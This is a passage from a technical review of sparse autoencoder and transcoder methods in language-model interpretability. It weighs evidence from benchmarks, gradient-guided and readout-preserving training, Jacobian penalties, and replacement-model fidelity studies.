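The SCR and TPP results deserve little weight. When Chanin tested SCR on artificial data, an SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, even at the standard setting of 10 ablated latents. At that setting, TPP scores barely correlated with how closely an SAE's dictionary matched the true directions. Karvonen's results are also inconsistent. Fine-tuning raised both scores for the existing TopK SAEs but modestly lowered them for the TopK SAEs trained from scratch.

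The remaining evaluations, RAVEL and probing, suggest that fine-tuning helps ReLU SAEs more than TopK ones. Karvonen's explanation is that ReLU SAEs start with worse reconstructions and that their L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which fine-tuning may correct. But correcting uniform shrinkage can't explain the better probing scores, because multiplying a latent's values by a constant doesn't change how well a classifier can use that latent to separate examples. Fine-tuning must also have changed which examples the latents fire on, or how strongly they fire on some examples compared with others.

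Probing uses only the encoder, so it doesn't detect changes to the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each latent had the wrong direction. The SAE's score for probing with five latents barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and its automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, but its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. In three of the four SAEs that Karvonen examined, fine-tuning changed the decoder more than the encoder, so probing and automated interpretability would miss much of the effect. RAVEL can detect it, and the RAVEL scores of TopK SAEs got worse after fine-tuning.

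Chen and colleagues report better SAEBench scores after adapting the model, but most of the differences are small. The score for probing with one latent rose by 0.028, from 0.732 to 0.760. The smallest reliable difference in Chanin's audit was 0.035, although that threshold comes from a different SAE. The largest gain was on SCR with 100 latents ablated, where the score rose from 0.400 to 0.526, but it hardly changed with 50 latents (0.448 to 0.447) and rose by only 0.017 with 500. Scores for automated interpretability and absorption were almost unchanged, and Chen and colleagues did not run RAVEL.

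### Why do end-to-end SAEs score lower?

The end-to-end SAEs also did worse on absorption, although they raised the model's loss about as much as the fine-tuned SAEs did. The two methods therefore seem to produce different latents that preserve the model's predictions about equally well.

Karvonen suggests that correlated batches may explain the difference. If a batch comes from a single passage about football, the update mostly reflects football, and the SAE may learn latents that mix concepts from that passage. But Karvonen trained all the SAEs from scratch on the same text in the same order, one passage at a time, to keep the comparison fair. The locally trained SAEs therefore had correlated batches too, and still scored higher. Correlated batches could explain the difference only if they do more harm when the loss includes KL.

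To test the effect of batch size directly, Karvonen fine-tuned TopK SAEs with either 2 or 32 passages per batch and found no significant difference in their SAEBench scores. However, the fine-tuning used only 25 million tokens, and the larger batches gave one-sixteenth as many updates for the same number of tokens. The result makes correlated batches a less likely explanation for changes during fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence about end-to-end training on 500 million tokens.

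The other explanation is that SAEBench gives higher scores to SAEs whose features match easily named concepts. A model may use combinations of features that have no simple name, and an SAE that represents them accurately would do badly on tests about countries, professions or first letters. In that case, end-to-end SAEs could be more faithful despite their lower scores.

The RAVEL result counts against this, though not decisively. RAVEL edits latents and runs the model, so an SAE whose latents match what the model uses should have an advantage, yet the end-to-end SAEs scored lower. But people choose the attributes that RAVEL tests, such as a city's country and language, and the model may not store them separately.

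The tidy-concepts explanation can also excuse a low score on any test that uses human labels, so it needs evidence from a test that uses neither human labels nor the training loss. For example, researchers could remove each latent's direction from the original model's activations and check whether the SAE correctly predicts how later activations change. If end-to-end SAEs predicted these changes better than fine-tuned ones, their low SAEBench scores would matter less.

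## Can gradients or linear readouts guide training instead?

Training can use information about what matters in an activation without comparing the model's outputs at every step. Olmo and colleagues (2024) used gradients to choose which latents an SAE activates. Deshpande (2026) trained SAEs to keep the information that linear predictors can extract from activations, in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*. Both methods changed what the SAE preserves at about the same reconstruction error, but there is only weak evidence that their latents are closer to the features the model uses.

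### Gradient SAEs

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggested that a feature both represents the input and acts on the output, and that a dictionary should be sparse in both respects. It proposed two extra penalties, one for spreading the effect on the model's loss over many latents and one for any effect the reconstruction leaves out. In a brief test on a one-layer transformer, the resulting latents seemed about as good as ordinary ones.

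Olmo and colleagues found that putting gradients into the SAE's loss tended to be unstable and expensive. Their gradient SAE keeps squared error as its loss and changes only the TopK rule, which ranks latents by

$$\mathrm{score}_i = u_i + \beta\, u_i\, |d_i \cdot g|$$

Here $u_i$ is the latent's value before selection, $d_i$ is its dictionary direction, and $g$ is the gradient of the model's cross-entropy with respect to the activation. The product $u_i |d_i \cdot g|$ estimates how much switching off the latent would change the model's loss. The SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores, at their original values $u_i$.

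The experiments used $\beta$ = 100,000, which sounds extreme, but the slopes $|d_i \cdot g|$ are tiny. They averaged 0.00002 to 0.00003 in samples of trained latents, so a typical score is three to four times the latent's value. In this invented example, the ranking changes:

| Latent | Value | Slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.000005 | 3.0 × 1.5 = 4.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.00001 | 2.0 × 2 = 4.0 |
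| C | 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1.5 × 4 = 6.0 |

With $k = 2$, ordinary TopK keeps A and B. The gradient SAE keeps A and C, so its code is (3.0, 0, 1.5). Training on this token then adjusts only A and C to reconstruct the activation. Over many tokens, latents with large effects on the model's loss get more of the training.

Olmo and colleagues trained their main SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2 small on about 14 million tokens, roughly 3% of what Braun and colleagues used for end-to-end training. At equal L0, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and raised the model's loss slightly less, especially when more latents were active. The advantage in loss also appeared on larger versions of GPT-2. Fewer latents were dead, meaning that they had stopped activating:

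| L0 | Gradient SAE | TopK | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 81% | 68% |
| 32 | 34% | 43% | 29% |
| 64 | 19% | 26% | 16% |

These figures count a latent as dead after only five batches without activity, so some of the latents may just be rare.

The comparison of loss increases also gives the gradient SAE an unfair advantage. The SAE uses the gradient to choose its latents, both in training and whenever it runs afterward, and the gradient depends on the actual next token. Some of the small improvement may come from this extra information about the token being predicted. Computing the gradient for a token sampled from the model's predictions would remove the advantage.

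Computing the gradient also requires a backward pass through the later layers. Chen and colleagues criticise gradient-based methods for this overhead and for still raising the loss significantly. Olmo and colleagues report no significant overhead on GPT-2, but GPT-2 is a small model.

### Does a stronger effect mean a more faithful latent?

The largest gain was in steering. For each latent in a random sample, Olmo and colleagues multiplied its dictionary direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits. They took the tokens with the highest results as the latent's associated tokens. Then they added the direction to activations and measured how much those tokens' total probability rose. On average, it rose more than five times as much with gradient SAEs as with TopK SAEs, and other tokens were affected less. Human raters found the two kinds of latent about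 equally interpretable.

The strongest latents in the two SAEs had similar effects. The average effect differed mainly because the gradient SAE had fewer latents that did almost nothing. A researcher who first picked out the influential latents in a TopK SAE would therefore probably see a smaller advantage for the gradient SAE. *Beyond Input Activations*, by Shu, Wu and colleagues, uses gradients to identify influential latents instead of to train them.

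The steering test also favours latents that point directly at output tokens, because it uses a latent's direction to decide which tokens should become more likely. A latent that marks a subject as plural, so that a later layer can choose the verb, might point at no particular token and score badly. The latent in the "erosion" example points at its token, so it would pass the test even though it bypasses the neuron the model normally uses. The selection rule counts effects that pass through later layers, since the gradient includes them, but the test gives them little weight.

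The gradient is also only a local approximation, so it can miss an important latent when the model is confident. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the correct one leads by 8 logits entirely because of one latent. The gradient estimate is that removing the latent would raise the loss by 0.003. Removing it would actually make the tokens equally likely and raise the loss by 0.69, about 260 times as much. Olmo and colleagues mention the similar risk that activations may sit on plateaus where small changes have little effect and larger ones matter.

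Still, gradients are often informative about single latents. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested them on four pairs of models and SAEs. When ablating a latent had any effect, the gradient predicted the effect's sign in 91–97% of cases. The gradient SAE's ranking relies on size and ignores sign, so this result doesn't directly support it. But sets of latents chosen by gradient also had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by linear probes.

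Gradients are less reliable for tracing effects from one TopK SAE to another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested five pairs of SAEs at neighbouring layers and found that in 74–89% of cases, zeroing one latent changed which latents the next SAE selected. A gradient estimate that keeps the original selection misses these changes.

### Preserving what a linear readout can predict

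Deshpande's method needs no gradients from the language model. It is based on whether a linear predictor, or readout, would make the same predictions after being refitted to the SAE's output. In the name "decoder-preserving", "decoder" means such a readout, not the SAE's own decoder.

Let the rows of $X$ be the activations of $n$ tokens, and let $y$ be a list of $n$ target values, such as 1 for verbs and 0 for other words. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, gives the predictions

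$$K_X\, y, \qquad K_X = X\left(X^\top X + n\lambda I\right)^{-1} X^\top$$

Refitting the readout to the reconstructions $\hat X$ gives $K_{\hat X}\, y$. The training loss adds the difference between the two, called distortion, to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \frac{\lVert X - \hat X \rVert^2}{\lVert X \rVert^2} + \gamma\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_y \lVert K_X y - K_{\hat X} y \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_y \lVert K_X y \rVert^2}$$

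The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. Training needs no labels because the averages are over random targets, and it can use stored activations. Each step takes about 21% longer than in local training.

Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error can give different readouts. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs the first as (1.5, 0) and the second perfectly. Another reconstructs the first perfectly and the second as (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per token. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, a readout trained on the original activations to pick out the first token gives that token a value of 0.5. Refitting the readout on the first SAE's reconstructions raises this value to 0.69, but refitting it on the second SAE's leaves it at 0.5. The reverse is true for a readout that picks out the second token.

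The new penalty only partly corrects the preference for high-variance directions. In the earlier example with variances of 9 and 1, setting $\lambda$ = 1 makes the distortion from omitting each direction (9/10)² = 0.81 and (1/2)² = 0.25, so the ratio falls from 9 to about 3. But the SAE would still keep the high-variance direction, which hardly affects the output in that example. Deshpande proves that higher-variance directions always take priority if all targets count equally and the only limit on the reconstruction is its number of dimensions. Sparsity or giving some targets more weight can change this order. In an experiment on artificial data, giving extra weight to a chosen family of targets reduced the median distortion for that family by 25% without visibly worsening reconstruction.

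The main experiment used three pairs of SAEs trained at block 8 of GPT-2 small. The two SAEs in each pair had the same starting weights and training data, but only one was trained with the penalty. All six had 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 31. In each pair, reconstruction error was only slightly lower with the penalty.

| Test | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Distortion on held-out data | 10.6–11.4% lower |
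| KL divergence on web text | 1.0–2.6% lower |
| Accuracy on indirect objects | 0.9–2.4 percentage points lower |
| Probing with five latents (one Pythia-160M pair) | 0.004 lower |

In the indirect-object task, the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The probing score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

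The size of the main gain depends partly on the choice of $\gamma$. Deshpande chose the smallest value that, in shorter trial runs, reduced distortion by at least 10% while keeping reconstruction error within 1% of the ordinary SAE's. A value eight times as large reduced distortion by about 24% but raised reconstruction error by about 7%.

These results show that squared error and L0 don't determine what information an SAE preserves. Whether the model uses that information is a separate question. The results also don't show that readouts are a good substitute for the model's outputs. If an SAE rotated all its reconstructions in the same way, a refitted readout could undo the rotation, so the distortion would not change. The model's later layers could not undo it because their weights are fixed. The squared-error term is meant to prevent such changes.

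A readout may also rely on information that the model does not use. When Guo and colleagues used linear probes to predict the effects of ablating single latents, the probes got the sign right in only 17–35% of cases. An SAE that preserves every readout equally will therefore use some of its capacity on information that has little effect on the model's behaviour.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the output

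A more direct approach is to keep squared error but give some directions more weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_M = (x - \hat{x})^\top M\, (x - \hat{x})$$

If $M$ is the identity matrix, this is ordinary squared error. If $M$ is the Fisher information matrix of the model's predictions, $M = J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(y) - yy^\top)J$, where $y$ is again the model's output probabilities, the loss is twice the earlier approximation to KL divergence. For small errors, a Fisher-weighted loss would therefore train the SAE for nearly the same goal as end-to-end training on KL alone, and would likewise fail to penalize errors that don't affect the output.

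$M$ is hard to use because it is different for every token and depends on all the later layers. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes the mismatch between squared error and this measure but doesn't compute the matrix in its experiments. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses Fisher information to improve the SAE's own updates so that rare latents learn as fast as common ones. It does not weight errors by their effect on a language model's output.

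The problem is simpler after the last layer, where a single fixed matrix turns the hidden state into logits. An SAE trained on the logits gives more weight to the directions that this matrix amplifies. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) compared SAEs trained on logits with SAEs trained on the hidden state, using three models with up to about 600 million parameters. The table shows how the fraction of variance explained changes when SAEs are trained on logits instead of the hidden state, averaged over three datasets and two sparsity levels.

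| Model | Change for logits | Change for hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.011 | −0.017 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | +0.010 | −0.002 |
| SmolLM2-360M | +0.036 | −0.054 |

The weighting works as intended, but the gains are small, and some may shrink with longer training. In a related comparison on a six-label task, the gap between two weightings fell from 0.020 to 0.002 when training ran about 17 times as long. Squared logit error also counts every token in the vocabulary equally, including those with almost no chance of coming next. A Fisher-weighted loss would give those tokens little weight.

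Another option is to add a small penalty for the errors that matter most. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) trains a dictionary for the rows of the unembedding matrix, with an extra loss that penalises errors in the top-ranked token's logit. In a pilot on Qwen3.5-9B, increasing the weight of this loss late in training reduced the error on selected logits without changing the variance explained. The dictionary is for weights instead of activations, but this is another case where a dictionary can improve in other ways without reconstructing better.

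*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* also tests a reweighted loss, but its weights depend on how much each latent's value varies, not on the model's output. The reweighting raised automated interpretability scores on Pythia-160M, but these scores are weak evidence about what the model uses.

Weights that are correct for the output may still be unsuitable for finding features. Xiao and Wilson tested this on artificial data with 16 known directions in eight dimensions, two of them active at a time. They measured success by the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions.

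| Where the features are sparse | Trained without output weighting | Trained on logits |
|---|---|---|
| Before the output scaling | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| After the output scaling | 0.48 | 0.84 |

The output matrix stretched directions by the same amounts in both cases, so knowing its sensitivity alone was not enough to predict which training method would find the features. In a separate experiment with features that were sparse before the scaling, undoing the scaling only in the loss raised the score from 0.48 to 0.63, while undoing it in the SAE's inputs as well raised it to 0.82.

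## Can training make the latents follow the model's own steps?

Training can bring latents closer to the model's own steps if it accounts for how a component turns its input into its output. Matching outputs alone allows a different computation, as with the KL-only SAEs that reached the right predictions through inaccurate later activations. Researchers have tried to prevent this by replacing components with transcoders and by adding penalties based on the Jacobian. Both methods have worked in small models whose correct features are known, but the evidence in large language models is mixed, partly because nobody knows their correct features.

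### From SAEs to transcoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how the next component uses it. A latent before an MLP affects a latent after it through many neurons, and each neuron's response depends on what else is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that tracing a behaviour through all these neurons tends to give a circuit too large to read.

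They used transcoders instead. In its simplest form, a transcoder reads the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output $y$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{in}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{out}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

An SAE at the same place would take $y$ as input and return an approximation of it. A transcoder instead approximates $y$ from the MLP's input, usually with many more latents than the MLP has neurons but only a few active at a time.

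This makes connections between latents much simpler. Each latent has an input direction and an output direction. If an earlier latent's output direction has a dot product of 0.5 with a later latent's input direction, a value of 2 in the earlier latent adds 1 to the later one before its ReLU. Apart from the effects of attention and normalisation, that 0.5 is the same for every prompt.

Transcoders can also be easier to label. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compared them with SAEs at three dictionary sizes. Skip transcoders, which add a linear function of the MLP's input to the prediction, had the best trade-off between interpretability and loss increase.

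Olah warns that a transcoder with clear latents and low error on its training data may still compute its output differently from the MLP, and so behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Each transcoder replaces only one step, which limits how far its computation can diverge from the model's, but it can still differ within that step.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah demonstrated this with a model that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate:

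$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each coordinate was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learned almost exactly the right latents, one for the positive side of each coordinate and one for the negative side.

Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The model handles $p$ by the same rule as any other input. The transcoder, however, learned a latent that recognises $p$ and outputs $p$, with the contribution

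$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Here $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers that set how closely an input must resemble $p$ to activate the latent. Training also adjusted the transcoder's latents for the first three coordinates so that they stayed off when the input was $p$.

This kind of memorisation occurs only when the transcoder's training data repeats an input and the training rewards sparsity. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity reward, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two.

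The general rule needs three active latents for $p$, each with a value of 1, but a single memorising latent can produce the same output. Memorising therefore lowers L0 on this input from 3 to 1. With output directions of length 1, it would also lower an L1 penalty from 3 to √3, or about 1.73. The more often $p$ is repeated, the more often this reduction applies.

Comparing outputs misses the problem. With $\lambda$ = 1 and $b$ = 2, the latent's value for $p$ is 3 − 2 = 1 and the output is exactly right. If the first coordinate rises to 1.1, the model's first three outputs become (1.1, 1, 1), but the memorising latent gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). Inputs with only one or two of these coordinates active never switch the latent on, so most of the other training data would not show the error.

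### Matching the Jacobian

The example also suggests a remedy. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the Jacobians of the model and the memorising latent are

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the model, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each output depends on all three inputs. Olah therefore added the squared difference between the Jacobians to the loss:

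$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

In this example the penalty is 6, because six entries differ by 1. Calculating whole Jacobians would take a lot of computation in a large model, so Olah multiplied both matrices by a random vector and compared the results. Each comparison takes little computation, and averaging over many suitable random vectors gives the same penalty up to a constant factor.

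Jacobian matching removed the memorising latent. The latents for the three coordinates still pointed slightly in the wrong directions, so the repair was incomplete.

A transcoder might also satisfy the penalty without becoming more faithful. Olah observed that latents can have large weights, which give them large gradients, and very negative biases, which keep them barely active. Such latents change the Jacobian but add little to the sparsity penalty. Olah reduced the problem by using a sparsity penalty based on tanh, which is closer to counting active latents than L1 is.

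Superposition may make a perfect match to the model's Jacobian undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian may contain one strong pattern for the feature and nine weak ones caused by the sharing. A good transcoder should leave out the weak ones. It is hard to know in advance how much mismatch to allow.

Olah calls these results preliminary. They show that sparsity can reward the wrong computation, but not how often this happens in language models. Real models also memorise some text, so a faithful transcoder should have some memorising latents.

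### Jacobian SAEs

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, rather than replacing the MLP. They wanted each output latent to depend on only a few input latents.

Let $z_x$ and $z_y$ be the codes of the input and output SAEs. To connect them, the method decodes $z_x$, runs the original MLP on the result, and encodes what comes out to get $z_y$. The Jacobian of this process has entries $J_{ij} = \partial z_{y,i} / \partial z_{x,j}$, and the loss is

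$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

Both SAEs use TopK with $k$ active latents, so at most $k^2$ entries can be non-zero on any token. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives two ordinary SAEs.

For example, suppose an MLP doubles both coordinates of its input, and the input is (2, 1). The input SAE has one latent per coordinate. If the output SAE also does, each output latent depends on only one input latent, and the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries sum to 2 + 2 = 4. If the output dictionary uses the diagonal directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, each output latent depends on both input latents, and the sum is 4 × √2 ≈ 5.66. Both dictionaries reconstruct the output (4, 2) perfectly with two active latents, so they differ only in the Jacobian penalty.

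The penalty isn't always enough to identify the right directions, though. If both SAEs use the diagonals, the sum is 4 again. The choice between the two bases then depends on the reconstruction and sparsity terms, applied to many different tokens.

With 32,000 latents in each SAE and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. Farnik and colleagues computed only the entries between active latents, or 1,024 per token with $k$ = 32, and derived a formula that avoids repeated backward passes. Training a pair of SAEs with the penalty took 72 minutes on Pythia-70M. One ordinary SAE took 33 minutes, so the penalty added about 9% to the time for two.

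The main experiments used the MLP at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. With $\lambda$ around 0.5, the Jacobian had far fewer large entries than with ordinary SAEs, the model's loss was only slightly worse, and automated interpretability scores were about the same. Stronger penalties damaged reconstruction, almost entirely in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues could not explain why.

The loss rewards a sparse Jacobian directly, so a comparison with randomly initialised models is more informative than the sparsity alone. Farnik and colleagues gave the language model new random weights and retrained the SAEs. The Jacobians were much less sparse than in the trained model, with or without the penalty, and the penalty increased sparsity by less. Jacobian sparsity therefore depends on something the model learned, unlike automated interpretability scores. It doesn't show that each connection between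 latents corresponds to a step in the model.

A Jacobian describes only the effects of small changes. Farnik and colleagues tested larger ones by subtracting 1 from input latents, whose median value was 2.5. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the Jacobian almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent. The connections through this MLP are therefore mostly close to linear, and the penalty made them more linear.

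These connections still start from the input SAE's reconstruction, so the Jacobian leaves out anything the MLP uses that the reconstruction lacks. The method also covers only one MLP at a time, and the published version works on the older MLP design used in GPT-2 and Pythia. Most recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two functions of the input. Farnik and colleagues think the method would be easy to extend to these.

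The Jacobian SAE paper does not compare Jacobian SAEs with transcoders numerically, because the two methods make different things sparse. A transcoder identifies units of computation inside the MLP, while a Jacobian SAE identifies which input latents produce a given output latent.

### A transformer with known features

In *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina compared SAEs and transcoders on a language model with known units. They trained a five-layer transformer on short children's stories. Each MLP had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could fire on any token, so the MLP's output was a weighted sum of eight known directions.

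The neurons were also fairly easy to interpret. One responded to loud noises, and another to the lesson at the end of a story. Descriptions written by a language model predicted with 86.6% accuracy when neurons would fire, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary transformer with the same loss.

Korznikov and colleagues trained both methods on the third MLP, with as many latents as the MLP had neurons. For each neuron's output direction, they found the most similar direction in the learned dictionary. The table gives the average cosine similarity over all neurons and three seeds.

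| Sparsity rule | Active latents | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK | 8 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK | 16 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK | 8 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka | 8 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

Transcoders did better in every configuration, and the differences between seeds were tiny. The best match among 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.24. So the SAEs learned something about the neurons, but even the transcoders were far from recovering them all exactly.

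Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can reconstruct well with convenient directions that the model doesn't use, while a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour. This explanation doesn't fully fit their results, because the SAE also reconstructed worse. With TopK and eight active latents, its normalised error was 0.036, compared with 0.009 for the transcoder.

The encoders may explain part of the difference. A transcoder can find the active neurons the same way the MLP does, by multiplying the input by a matrix and keeping the largest values. An SAE has to work out from the output alone which eight of 8,192 overlapping directions produced it, and a single matrix multiplication may not be enough. Some of the SAE's disadvantage could come from a weak encoder rather than from the goal of reconstruction. Training the same SAE dictionary with a more thorough search for the best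 code would help test this.

A related objection is that the transcoder has nearly the same form as the MLP it imitates. Korznikov and colleagues reply that its advantage remained when they changed the number of active latents or the sparsity rule. This only partly answers the objection, because every version still had one layer of sparse units, as the MLP does. A gated MLP with thousands of active neurons would be a harder test.

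### How much of the MLP do transcoders capture?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, also October 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many latents were close copies of single neurons. The paper calls a latent a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

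About two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, these neuron-like latents made up only 6–37% of the dictionary but 58–83% of all activations. They made up a smaller share of activations in early layers.

To test whether transcoders compute in the same way as the MLP, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between their Jacobians:

$$\cos(J, J') = \frac{\sum_{ij} J_{ij} J'_{ij}}{\lVert J \rVert_F\, \lVert J' \rVert_F}$$

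By this measure, the memorising latent in the toy example would score 1/√3, or 0.58, at the repeated point. A transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. Its neuron-like latents alone scored the same, and the rest scored about 0.05.

They repeated the test on six Gemma 3 transcoders, two for each of the 4B, 12B and 27B models. As a baseline, they kept only the MLP's most active neurons, matching the number of active latents in the transcoder. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 below this baseline, and neuron-like latents accounted for nearly all of the remaining agreement.

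The baseline has a built-in advantage because the MLP's Jacobian is the sum of its neurons' contributions, and the baseline keeps some of those contributions exactly. Olah's point about superposition also applies, since a good transcoder might score lower by leaving out weak patterns that neurons produce as a side effect. But neither point explains why the other latents scored so close to zero, because useful combinations of neurons should also reproduce part of the Jacobian.

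Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders from different seeds and looked for stable latents, meaning those that appeared in both runs. In most of their TopK transcoders, more than half of the stable latents were neuron-like. But their JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 latents had about 67,000 stable latents and only 13,000 neuron-like ones, so most of its stable latents must represent something other than a single neuron. The paper doesn't explain these latents, and its claim that only neuron-like latents are stable is too broad.

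Some of the other latents may be badly trained. In a TopK transcoder, their input directions still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting points after training, while those of neuron-like latents had almost none. Starting every latent at a neuron's input direction raised the share of latents with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. The higher similarity is partly left over from the starting point, but Jacobian agreement also rose.

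In another experiment, they added a loss that pulls each latent towards a combination of four neurons. This improved Jacobian agreement over an ordinary transcoder, but it raised the fraction of variance unexplained by 0.018 and increased the KL divergence. A transcoder can therefore follow the MLP more closely while predicting its outputs less accurately.

An arithmetic test suggests that ignoring latents that don't resemble neurons would be a mistake. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected 87 latents related to addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing all of them lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 most neuron-like ones lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They treat the 24 as artefacts of training. But removing both groups together lowered accuracy by much more than the sum of the two separate drops, so the 24 may matter once the others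 are gone.

Transcoders also find some concepts that single neurons don't represent cleanly. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, researchers studying Gemma 3 4B selected the latent and the neuron that best detected the phrase. The text that activated the latent most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0% for the neuron.

### Do the two results agree?

Transcoders can be better than SAEs at reproducing the MLP's computation and still worse than the model's own neurons. Korznikov and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs, while Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with neurons. Both studies also found that transcoders tended to learn individual neurons.

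A neuron is a good reference only if the model uses it as a separate unit. Korznikov and colleagues built their transformer to use its neurons this way. They then trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the transformer's sparse MLP, which has 8,192. Each original neuron mostly affected about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 original ones. A transcoder that recovered the original neurons from the dense MLP would be correct, even though few of its latents would resemble individual dense neurons.

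If large language models resemble that dense MLP, the number of neuron-like latents is weak evidence about faithfulness. The Jacobian results are stronger evidence, because a combination of neurons can match the Jacobian without resembling any single neuron. A useful next test would be to train transcoders on the dense MLP and check whether they recover the original 8,192 units. This would show whether transcoders can undo superposition or mainly copy neurons that are already easy to find.

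### How closely do replacement models match?

A replacement model is the original model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

One latent can then represent a feature that several layers build together, which makes circuits smaller. Ameisen and colleagues used this kind of transcoder to match the original model's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. Single-layer transcoders of the same total size did worse. Errors build up because each layer receives the output of earlier replacements, but the transcoders were trained on activations from the original model.

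Later results are hard to compare with that 50%. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement model chose the same most likely token as the original 0.6-billion-parameter language model 98.7% of the time. The prompts came from the study's own tasks, while Ameisen and colleagues excluded any prompt on which their original model was very confident. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that cross-layer transcoders now match models this closely on ordinary text.

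Shabalin and Piotrowski report replacement scores, which measure how much of the influence on an output passes through latents instead of error nodes. Two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, had median scores of 0.66, so about a third of the influence passed through error nodes. Single-layer transcoders for other models scored between 0.40 and 0.62.

Replacing every layer also remains difficult in image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to normal when transcoders replaced only late layers but fell when they replaced all layers for every part of the image. Cross-layer and single-layer transcoders did about equally well.

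By some measures, the model's own neurons can make a better replacement than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction for their combined output. This gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders, but larger reconstruction errors. The comparison is biased towards neurons, because they trained the correction partly on KL divergence and gave the transcoders no such correction.

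A closer match in outputs could also come from shortcuts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that common sparsity penalties encourage such shortcuts. For example, Ameisen and colleagues used a penalty that applies tanh to a latent's value times the combined length of all its output directions. Suppose two latents in different layers each write a vector of length 1, and the quantity inside tanh is 1 for each. Their total penalty is 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. If one early latent writes both vectors instead, its combined length is √2 and its penalty is tanh(√2) = 0.89. The penalty falls by the same amount whether the model builds one feature across both layers or computes the later vector from the earlier one.

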